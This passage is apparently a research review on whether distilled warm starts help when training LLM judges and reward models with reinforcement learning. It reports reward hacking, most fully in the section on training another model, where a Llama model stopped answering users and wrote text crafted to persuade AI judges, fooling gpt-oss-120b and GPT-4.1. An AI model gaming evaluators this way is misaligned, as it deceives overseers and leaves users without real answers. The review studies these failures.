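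Other work questions how much visible reasoning habits, such as self-correction, explain a model's performance. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models with different prompts and found that the frequency of four such behaviours did not correlate well with final performance. The prompt that brought the largest gains produced the shortest answers on average. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) reports that models that process images and text show self-correction before reinforcement learning, and that this may not correlate with better reasoning. In the same paper, fine-tuning followed by GRPO still beat either method alone at both 3 and 7 billion parameters.

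The difference between Qwen and Llama models fits some of the results for judges. A warm start on short explanations helped *Think-J*'s Llama judge more than full traces helped RM-R1's Qwen judge. But J1 greatly improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no warm start, so Llama models don't always need one. J1's model was larger than the Llama model in the puzzle experiments, was already trained to follow instructions, and had a prompt that explained how to judge. No study described here trains Qwen and Llama judges with and without the same warm start.

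### Does a warm start steady training?

Chen and colleagues plot the reward and trace length for two runs with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. With pure RL, the traces grew steadily longer as the judge learned to reason, but the reward dropped sharply near the end. With a distilled warm start, the traces started long, became shorter, and then gradually grew longer again, while the reward rose smoothly.

The early shortening makes sense because a distilled judge starts with its teacher's style and can drop whatever doesn't help it reach a verdict. Hong and colleagues' judge shortened its output in the same way. The late drop in the pure RL run is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting, but overfitting usually lowers scores on new examples while training reward stays high, and in this run the training reward fell.

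*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a feedback loop that could contribute. Rewarding successful attempts makes a model more likely to repeat them. This lowers its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. The model then tries fewer alternatives and reinforces an even narrower set. This loop alone would make the reward level off, so a sharp fall needs an additional cause. Chen and colleagues do not report entropy, so their curves cannot test this explanation.

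The two runs also had different rewards, since only the pure RL judge earned a point for correct formatting. A drop in the combined reward doesn't show whether the judge became less accurate or stopped following the format. The prompts may have differed too, because the first curve is labeled "Cold Start RL", which is also the paper's name for training with the short prompt.

With one run of each kind, the curves show that pure RL can become unstable and that a warm-started run can stay steady, but not how often either happens. Repeating both runs with several random seeds but the same prompt and reward would test the claim. Plotting accuracy separately from formatting would help identify the cause of a collapse.

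Results from other judges suggest that a warm start alone doesn't determine whether training is stable. J1's traces settled at a stable length without one, while DeepSeek-GRM had a large warm start and still tended to collapse on some kinds of task when the penalty for drifting from its reference model was too small. Instability late in training also does limited harm, because a developer can keep a checkpoint from before performance drops.

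### RM-R1's proof that imitation is not enough

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for following distillation with reinforcement learning. It builds on the earlier lemma, in which a shortcut fails on a smaller share of the filtered data ($\varepsilon$) than of all the data ($\delta$).

The proposition compares two judges, one that always follows sound judgement and one that always follows the shortcut. It assumes that the labels match sound judgement exactly.

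| | Sound judge | Shortcut judge | Benefit of switching to sound judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the fine-tuning data | 0 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Average reward in reinforcement learning | 1 | $1-\delta$ | $\delta$ |

Because $\delta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, reinforcement learning gives the judge a stronger incentive to abandon the shortcut. Sound judgement is also the only policy that earns the maximum reward.

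The mathematics is correct, but RM-R1 does not meet the lemma's conditions, because it rewrote the failed traces and kept the pairs. If the filter removes nothing, $\varepsilon$ equals $\delta$ and the advantage disappears.

The proposition also compares two datasets more than two training methods. It defines both objectives by the share of correct verdicts, so with either method the incentive would be $\delta$ on the full data and only $\varepsilon$ on the filtered data. It supports training on pairs where the shortcut fails, whatever the method.

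Even where the incentive exists, GRPO might not respond to it. The proposition considers judges that always give the same verdict on the same pair. A judge that always takes the shortcut would get no signal, like the judge that always picks the first response, so it would never learn to stop, however much reward it was missing. To learn, it would have to try the alternative occasionally.

Chen and colleagues add that a small fine-tuning set might contain no examples where the shortcut fails. If the shortcut fails on each of $N$ independent examples with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability of such a set is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, or $(1-\varepsilon)^{8700}$ for RM-R1's 8,700 traces.

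| How often the shortcut fails | Chance that 8,700 traces contain no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 42% |
| 1 in 12,600 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 92% |

The fine-tuning data would probably include at least one such case unless they were rarer than about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the 64,000 pairs for reinforcement learning would contain about six, which are unlikely to change the judge's behavior. Omissions are more likely in *Think-J*, whose 707 traces would have at least an even chance of missing any kind of case rarer than about 1 in 1,000.

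The proof's second interpretation treats the teacher's own behaviour as the shortcut and assumes that the teacher is rarely wrong. That assumption doesn't fit RM-R1, where Claude was wrong on about 25% of the fine-tuning pairs. Those pairs stayed in the data with the right answer attached, so the teacher's errors were visible in training.

A stronger reason to add reinforcement learning after imitation is that fine-tuning gives little weight to a short answer. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes a reward model that takes video of a robot and outputs written reasoning and a number for the robot's progress. Because the number is a small part of the text, fine-tuning puts little emphasis on its accuracy compared with the fluency of the reasoning. Adding reinforcement learning concentrated the training signal on the number, and robots trained with the resulting rewards succeeded more often. Fine-tuning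 a judge has the same problem, because its verdict is also short.

### Overfitting to the teacher

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) reports a direct case of overfitting in agents, models that act through tools over many steps. The researchers ran 300 steps of GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model from several starting points. The run that started from a model trained on an expert's demonstrations earned more reward in training than the run from the original model, but its validation performance fell back to the original model's level. The researchers suspect that the model copied details of the expert's solutions to the training tasks, and that reinforcement learning on the same tasks then amplified those details.

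RM-R1 reduces that risk by using different pairs for imitation and reinforcement learning, whereas Hu and colleagues use some pairs for both. Neither group tests whether the overlap matters for a judge.

The training method used for the warm start may matter too. In *SPECS*, a 2026 conference paper on models that handle images and text, Chen, Shi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can tie a model too closely to the style of its examples. They found that a warm start generalised better when the model learned from preferences between its own outputs, with an emphasis on format and structure. EvalPlanner and *Think-J* also benefited from contrasting good traces with bad ones, but they did this in place of online reinforcement learning. The same contrasts could prepare a judge for online reinforcement learning, but none of the recipes compared here uses them that way.

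### When imitation narrows exploration

Fine-tuning could also hurt by making a model too confident to try alternatives. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Learning While Staying Curious* (2026). They fine-tuned the model on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then ran 500 steps of GRPO. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with several variants. Their own variant, CurioSFT, encourages uncertainty where the reasoning could branch. The others include GEM, PSFT and DFT, earlier methods that keep a model from becoming overconfident or moving too far from its starting point.

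| Fine-tuning method | Entropy after fine-tuning | Mathematics score after fine-tuning | Mathematics score after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 21.2 | 47.3 |
| Ordinary | 0.31 | 48.5 | 53.7 |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4 | 54.4 |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3 | 56.2 |
| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3 | 56.8 |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0 | 58.7 |

An ordinary warm start added 6.4 points to the final mathematics score, far more than the 0.6 points in RM-R1's ablation, but only 1.1 points on three tests outside mathematics. CurioSFT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 5 points, which shows that the choice of imitation method can matter almost as much as having a warm start at all.

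Wang, Gu and colleagues attribute this lead to exploration, and they show entropy falling rapidly during ordinary fine-tuning. But the final entropy they report for the fine-tuned model, 0.31, is twice that of the model before fine-tuning. Entropy also doesn't predict the final ranking. GEM has by far the highest entropy but finishes below PSFT, which has less than half as much. The five methods' scores after fine-tuning predict their final ranking almost perfectly.

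*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) reports the same limitation in agents that use the command line. The version with the highest entropy after training solved fewer tasks than another version. High entropy may reflect useful alternatives or just noise.

Reinforcement learning without a warm start can also make a model's outputs less varied. *ExpRL* (2026) compares ways to prepare a model before a final stage of reinforcement learning with sparse rewards. Among the methods that learn from fresh attempts, ordinary GRPO lost entropy fastest and solved the fewest previously unsolvable problems. Training a model on its own outputs also prepared it less well than the paper's method. A self-generated warm start avoids the teacher's habits, but on this evidence it may not leave a model any better prepared.

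None of these experiments measures exploration in a judge. A judge has only two possible verdicts, so it needs to explore different analyses, including which criteria to apply and which claims to check. Entropy averaged over a whole trace would mix those decisions with trivial choices of wording.

### A better start and a better finish

If the score after fine-tuning reliably predicted the score after reinforcement learning, developers could choose a warm start without running reinforcement learning on every candidate. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters and averaged each model's scores over seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after fine-tuning explained 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

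Some choices that raised the score after fine-tuning lowered it after reinforcement learning. Models fine-tuned on the same data for eight epochs scored higher after fine-tuning than those fine-tuned for two, but lower after reinforcement learning. Training on only the shortest solutions tended to have the same effect. With more fine-tuning examples, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct had a higher final score, while Qwen3-4B-Base ended at about the same level. Qwen's final score fell when Kang and colleagues repeated the same examples for more epochs.

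*PriFT* (2026) also found that DFT, which weights each token by the probability the model already gives it, produced a stronger model than ordinary fine-tuning, but one that gained less from reinforcement learning. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' experiments, the DFT model started level with the ordinarily fine-tuned one and gained slightly more, so this pattern depends on the setup.

Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors of the final result than the ordinary score. One is the loss on held-out reasoning examples, where a rise is a sign of overfitting. This loss is useful only for comparing models fine-tuned on data from the same source. The other is Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct. When they varied the number of examples and epochs for Llama, the rank correlation with the final result was 0.75 for the ordinary score, 0.94 for the loss and 0.95 for Pass@64.

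Pass@64 would be useless for a judge that chooses between two answers, because a judge that guesses at random would get at least one verdict right 99.2% of the time in seven tries and almost always in 64. Measuring the share of pairs on which most of the 64 verdicts are right would reduce the effect of luck, but it is unknown how well that share works as a predictor for judges.

This uncertainty affects the earlier disagreement about long and short traces, which Hong and colleagues compared before reinforcement learning and Huang and colleagues compared afterwards. The mathematics results make it plausible that one trace style could do better before reinforcement learning and worse after it, although in those results the short solutions started well and finished badly.

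## Does the starting point change more than the accuracy of the verdict?

The starting point can affect how a judge reasons and how models trained on its rewards behave, even when the judge's accuracy stays the same. In one experiment, two judges agreed equally well with a stronger model's scores, but only one had been trained on that model's reasoning traces. Models trained on the two judges' rewards behaved very differently. The evidence on the judge's own reasoning is more mixed, because a judge can start with sound reasoning and lose it during reinforcement learning.

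### Right verdicts with unsupported reasons

A correctness reward checks only the verdict, so a judge can choose the longer response because of its length, then write criteria that make the choice look reasoned. In RM-R1's sickle-cell example, the poor rubric led to a wrong verdict, which a correctness reward would have penalised. Poor reasoning is harder to correct when the verdict is right, because the reward does not penalise it.

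In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens as they trained a judge called STEP-GRM. For each pair of responses, the judge writes a rubric, marks each criterion as favouring A, B or neither, and then gives an overall verdict.

STEP-GRM had a distilled warm start. The teacher, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, judged pairs from four preference datasets, and the researchers kept the traces whose verdicts matched the labels. They fine-tuned the judge on 20,000 of these traces. The fine-tuned judge then judged each remaining pair eight times. For reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled 5,000 of the pairs that it had judged correctly two to six times.

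They tested the traces on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators explain their preferences in writing. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, turned these explanations into reference evaluations and compared the judge's traces with them. The results cover three measures:

- Outcome accuracy is the share of pairs on which the final verdict matches the human preference.
- Process consistency is how closely the judge's criteria match the human ones in meaning.
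- Local accuracy is how often the judge favours the right response on the criteria that match.

| Training | Outcome accuracy | Process consistency | Local accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled warm start only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Then RL on the verdict alone | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| Then RL with both added signals (STEP-GRM) | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |
| STEP-GRM without the criterion reward | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
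| STEP-GRM without the rubric guidance | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |

Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone raised the judge's verdict accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered its local accuracy by 4.3 points, so its reasons became less reliable. During training without the criterion reward, the outcome reward rose steadily while agreement on individual criteria fell sharply.

Every row begins with the same distilled warm start, so the table does not compare starting points. It does show that a judge's reasoning can get worse after a warm start if training rewards only the verdict. This happened even though the judge had learned from 20,000 traces, more than twice as many as RM-R1.

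The choice of pairs may have made this worse. A judge that guesses at random on a pair has a 93% chance of being right two to six times out of eight, while a judge that gets the pair right 95% of the time has only a 6% chance. The filter is therefore more likely to keep pairs on which lucky guesses are common. A judge trained on a broader mixture might keep more of its original reasoning.

The measurements could also be biased because the teacher and Qwen3.5-Plus both belong to the Qwen family. A judge that moved away from its teacher's style could lose points even if its reasons were equally good. The human explanations limit this problem, but Qwen3.5-Plus restated them before making the comparison. Having people check a sample of the traces would show how much of the decline is real.

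### How STEP-GRM rewards individual criteria

STEP-GRM's first added signal comes from a separate model called a probe. To build it, Chen, Zhao and colleagues split teacher traces into single criteria and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to identify which response each criterion favours. The probe receives the request, both responses and one criterion. It does not receive the rest of the rubric or the judge's verdict, so they cannot influence its answer.

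The criterion reward, $R_{\text{crit}}$, is the share of the judge's criteria on which the probe reaches the same decision. The total reward is $R_{\text{out}} + R_{\text{crit}} + 0.2R_{\text{fmt}}$, where $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards correct formatting.

Suppose the judge correctly chooses response A and marks all five of its criteria in A's favour. The probe agrees on three, rates one a tie and favours B on the other. With full marks for format, the trace earns 1 for the verdict, 0.6 for the criteria and 0.2 for format, a total of 1.8. A trace with the same verdict and five supported criteria earns 2.2. A reward for correctness alone would give both traces the same score. If every trace in the group reached the right verdict, that reward would provide no training signal, whereas the criterion reward can still separate the traces.

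The second signal guides the choice of criteria. The judge first writes a trace without help. The same model then recalculates the probability of each token with a high-quality reference rubric in its prompt. Let $\Delta_t$ be the change in log-probability. The training weight for that token is

$$g_t = \sigma(5\Delta_t),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the rubric raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the weight is 0.97. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the weight is 0.03. Training therefore favours the parts of the judge's own trace that fit the reference rubric. The finished judge uses neither the rubric nor the probe.

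The last two rows of the table show that removing the criterion reward lowers local accuracy below its level after the warm start, and removing the rubric guidance does the same for process consistency, so the judge needs both signals to improve on both measures.

This approach still relies on a teacher. When the researchers replaced the trained probe with an untrained Qwen3-32B, eight times its size, the 4-billion-parameter judge's average over RewardBench and RM-Bench fell from 79.7 to 78.9. With verdict-only training, the judge averaged 78.3. The teacher's judgements on single criteria were thus more useful than a larger probe, though these differences are small. The traces differed much more, so a developer who looked only at benchmark accuracy would miss most of what the method changed.

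### When the reasoning disappears

A judge trained by pure RL can also stop reasoning altogether. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, observed this in a task much like judging, where a model reads a research goal and descriptions of two methods, then predicts which method will score higher on a benchmark. They built 11,488 pairs from published leaderboards, removed the results from the descriptions, and held back 869 pairs for testing. They counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right method in both presentation orders, so random guessing scores 25%.

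They trained Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on. A correct prediction earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3, while formatting could add or subtract 1. Most runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that encourages exploration through looser clipping. The researchers compared pure RL with two warm starts:

- The first used explanations from research papers that had tested both methods. A language model extracted them, and they covered 170 training pairs.
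- The second used GPT-5's rubric-based traces, following RM-R1's approach. GPT-5 chose correctly on 1,369 of 2,125 pairs, which gave 2,738 examples after the researchers swapped the order of the methods.

The table also includes results on 705 pairs from fields other than language processing and on 1,750 pairs from a different research group.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Main test | Other fields | Independent test | Reasoning during RL |
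|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure RL with DAPO | 72.73 | 45.96 | 65.94 | Disappeared |
| Explanations from papers, then DAPO | 71.35 | 48.37 | 61.83 | Stayed coherent |
| GPT-5 traces, then DAPO | 68.93 | 41.10 | 56.46 | Stayed coherent |
| Explanations from papers, then Dr. GRPO | 71.35 | 49.08 | 67.49 | Shrank and became superficial |
| Fine-tuning on labels, no reasoning | 77.10 | 45.67 | 63.43 | None |

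In the pure RL run, the outputs suddenly grew much longer after about 23,000 steps and the reward dropped. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the required format and an answer, and the reward recovered. When the researchers penalised responses under 600 characters and strengthened the penalty for drift from the original model, the model repeated three or four sentences before its answer.

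The reward gave no extra credit for reasoning, so a nine-token output could earn the same 4 points as a careful analysis. Qwen3-8B could also do the main task well without writing any reasoning, as the last row of the table shows. Starting from a model that could already reason did not prevent the collapse.

Both warm starts kept the reasoning coherent under DAPO, even though one covered only 170 pairs. But the same warm start did not keep it coherent under Dr. GRPO. The traces grew shorter, and some included the claim that a method was better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates. Coherence therefore depended on both the starting point and the reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers judged coherence by inspecting traces, without scoring it, and they report only one run of each kind.

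The warm starts did not make the predictions more accurate overall. On the main test, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.4-point gap between reinforcement learning alone and the first warm start could be chance. The warm start on GPT-5's traces did worse than the other reinforcement learning runs on all three tests. Before reinforcement learning, these traces had barely improved the model, which scored 25.54, compared with 37.51 for the model trained on explanations from papers.

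Coherent reasoning also did not remove shortcuts. On the main test, the newer method was usually the better one. The DAPO model that had learned from paper explanations scored 78.2% when the newer method was better and 60.5% when the older one was. The model trained with RL alone scored 77.6% and 73.0%. Both models also scored about 12 points higher when the better method had the longer description. A developer who read only the first model's coherent traces could easily trust its predictions too much.

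### Does the verdict depend on the trace?

A trace can be coherent without affecting the verdict. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests that could apply to judges, though it uses them on puzzles and other reasoning tasks.

The first test, causal importance, cuts the trace after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and makes the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's original answer at that point and $p_T$ its probability after the full trace. The score averages the distance between the two:

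$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two probabilities of giving that answer, which is zero when they are equal. If a judge gives its eventual verdict a 95% probability before it writes any analysis, and that probability never changes, its score is zero and the analysis plays no part in the decision.

In the second test, sufficiency, GPT-4o-mini gets the trace with the answer removed and tries to work out the answer, once with the question and once without. The trace passes if the two answers match. The test would need adjusting for pairwise judges, since two random verdicts match half the time.

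Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks using reinforcement learning that rewarded the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without reasoning reached similar accuracy. The researchers then chose eight tasks where both scores had been near zero and fine-tuned the model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning.

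| Traces before RL | Causal importance after RL | Sufficiency after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy after reinforcement learning also rose, from about 30% with no traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of traces. The traces contained no separate final answer, so the model learned a way to work through the task.

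In these experiments the scores kept improving during reinforcement learning, whereas STEP-GRM's reasoning deteriorated when only the verdict earned a reward. The tasks may explain the difference. When a model rearranges a grid of numbers step by step, one wrong step usually gives a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also rewards correct steps. A judge that compares responses on five criteria can get two of them wrong and still choose the better response, so rewarding correct verdicts does less to keep its reasoning sound.

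Changing the reward can also make traces matter, without using traces from a teacher. Yu and colleagues added either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward and raised both while keeping accuracy about the same. This did not reliably help on tasks where the model began near zero accuracy. For a judge that already gets many verdicts right, changing the reward this way could be an alternative to a distilled warm start.

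### What happens when the judge trains another model

Benchmarks test a judge on fixed answers, but a model trained against a judge changes its answers to get higher scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable judges trained from different starting points remain in this setting, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

They treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score without reasoning. Others first imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then trained with GRPO. A third group skipped the imitation and used reinforcement learning alone. Their reward was

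$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

for a predicted score $\hat{s}$ and a correct score $s$, or −1 for an unreadable score. A judge that was off by three points still earned 0.89.

The researchers then used the judges to train three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in runs of up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, they had gpt-oss-120b score the models' answers to 1,000 new requests. The agreement column below shows Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

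| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | How gpt-oss-120b scored the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Scores fell as training continued |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with gpt-oss-120b's rubrics | 89.72 | Scores fell as training continued |
| Qwen3-4B, RL alone | 85.10 | Scores stayed low or fell |
| Qwen3-8B, RL alone | 85.99 | Scores stayed low or fell |
| Qwen3-4B, distilled then RL | 85.94 | Scores became very high |
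| Qwen3-8B, distilled then RL | 89.34 | Scores became very high |

The 8-billion-parameter judge trained by RL alone and the 4-billion-parameter distilled judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well. Models trained with the RL-only judge learned to exploit its errors, so they scored higher with that judge but did not earn similarly high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Models trained with the distilled judge earned high scores from both. Agreement on fixed answers did not predict this difference. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table and still led to reward hacking.

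But the high scores did not mean that the answers were good. The models that learned from distilled judges improved slowly for most of the training, then their scores climbed rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read the outputs of one of them, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found that it had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text designed to persuade an AI judge that its response deserved a high score. It did this consistently across more than 100 examples, and gpt-oss-120b failed to detect the trick even after the researchers changed its instructions several times.

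The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 compared the Llama model's answers with a baseline model's on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark of user requests. On creative writing, the Llama model scored 89.6, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2 and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4. The two Qwen models scored lower than the Llama model on this benchmark, so the size of the effect depends on the model being trained as well as on the judge.

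Both kinds of judge therefore failed, but a developer would notice the failures at different times. The judges trained by RL alone led to answers that gpt-oss-120b rated poorly, so an independent check by a stronger model would reveal the problem. That check would rate the model trained with the distilled judges very highly, so a developer would have to read its answers, or use a very different kind of test, to discover that they were useless.

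The experiment supports distillation more narrowly, as a way to match what gpt-oss-120b rewards. For that goal, learning from the stronger judge's reasoning worked far better than learning from its scores, and Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that access to the reasoning was essential. Imitation also seems to have supplied most of the skill, since the later reinforcement learning mainly reduced the share of badly formatted outputs, from 5–10% to below 1%.

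The length of the reasoning may account for some of this. The researchers trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on gpt-oss-120b traces written with different amounts of effort. The judges averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning, and their agreement was 79.88, 85.99 and 89.34 respectively. Models trained with the shortest-reasoning judge showed the worst reward hacking, and only those trained with the longest-reasoning judge scored consistently high. The comparison with RL alone did not hold trace length fixed, so a judge trained without a teacher but encouraged to reason for longer might have done better.

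### Other tests with trained models

Two developers of distilled judges also used them to train other models and got better results on the usual benchmarks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues used STEP-GRM to label answers as preferred or rejected, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO. The table shows Arena-Hard scores and length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores. In both benchmarks, another model judges the answers.

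| Source of the preferences | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork-RM, a scalar reward model | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| RubricRM, another rubric-based judge | 52.9 | 41.3 |
| STEP-GRM, 4B | 53.3 | 41.2 |
| STEP-GRM, 8B | 56.6 | 42.1 |

The larger STEP-GRM led on both, but by only 1.5 and 0.6 points over the scalar model. The test cannot show whether better reasons produced the improvement, because it leaves out the judge trained on the verdict alone, which shares STEP-GRM's warm start and data but has less reliable traces. DPO also uses a fixed set of answers, which gives a model less opportunity to find a judge's weaknesses than GRPO does.

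Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using scores from their distilled judge CE-RM as the reward. Training ran for 250 steps on requests drawn from a set of 50,000.

| Reward for training Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| CE-RM with separate criteria for each response | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
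| CE-RM | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

CE-RM gave the best results, improving on the untrained Qwen3-14B's scores of 77.4, 17.1 and 24.7. Its advantage over CompassJudger1 was smaller than reward-model benchmarks would suggest. CE-RM averaged 21 points more on five of those benchmarks (77.4 against 56.5), but the models trained with them were 3 to 10 points apart. Writing one set of criteria for all responses to a request lets GRPO compare them by the same standard, and the version without it did no better overall than CompassJudger1.

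Neither of these tests includes a judge trained by RL alone, so they show that distilled judges can be useful but not that distillation is the reason. *Reward Reasoning Model*'s test, where a small judge's labels worked about as well as GPT-4o's, has the same limitation.

The Llama model's success on the same benchmark is a reason to treat the creative writing scores with caution. CE-RM raised Qwen3-8B's score by 34.7 points on creative writing, compared with 8.4 on hard prompts. This doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen3-8B had learned to deceive the judge, since it trained for 250 steps, far fewer than the Llama model needed, and writing style may be easier to improve than programming or mathematics. Human ratings of a sample of the stories would show whether the writing had improved.

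### What a judge can inherit from its teacher

The Llama model was trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge and never received a reward from gpt-oss-120b, yet it found outputs that fooled both. One explanation is that the small judge acquired gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning. The judges trained by RL alone did not share those weaknesses, so the outputs that fooled them did not fool gpt-oss-120b.

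The other explanation is that the distilled judge was harder to fool. It may have rejected the crude tricks that worked on other judges, leaving only tricks strong enough to deceive almost any language model. GPT-4.1's failure supports this, since the small judge never learned from GPT-4.1. The models were also slow to start improving, which fits because a stronger trick would take longer to find.

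If weaknesses pass from teacher to student, a developer should check the trained model with a judge from an unrelated family. If the weaknesses are common to language models, another AI judge may not help, and only people or tests with known answers can check the model reliably. To help tell which explanation is right, researchers could distill judges from several unrelated teachers, train a model against each judge, and have all the teachers score the results. If a trick fooled only the teacher of the judge that the model was trained against, that would be strong evidence that the weakness was inherited.

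Research on models that write answers gives another reason to suspect that a distilled reward model inherits traits from its teacher. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that an AI judge favoured models fine-tuned on that judge's own outputs for most of the model pairs it tested on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. The bias was strongest for the smallest students, such as Llama-3-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. One suggested reason is that small models mostly pick up recurring features of the teacher's text, such as its format, which the judge then recognises.

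That work concerns students that write answers, and a student that judges answers might behave differently. A judge distilled from GPT-4o could learn to prefer answers in GPT-4o's style, or it could learn only how to structure an analysis. A preference for that style might affect small judges most, and those are the judges for which developers most often recommend a teacher. It could also inflate a judge's benchmark results when the judge and the benchmark rely on related models.

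Reinforcement learning can correct an inherited bias when the bias leads to verdicts that disagree with independent labels. In RM-R1, for example, o3's tendency to put helpfulness ahead of safety had no visible effect, as the distilled judge did as well in RewardBench's Safety category as the pure RL judge with the same prompt. A bias that rarely changes the verdict would be harder to remove because a correctness reward does not penalise it.

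Training a judge without the teacher's traces does not remove the teacher's influence if the teacher also supplies the labels. The RL-only judges in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment learned from gpt-oss-120b's scores, and JudgeLRM learned from GPT-4's. In both cases, reinforcement learning rewarded the judge for reproducing the labelling model's preferences, including any mistaken ones. To measure what the traces alone pass on, a developer would need to train every judge on human labels or known answers and vary only whether it also learned from the teacher's traces.
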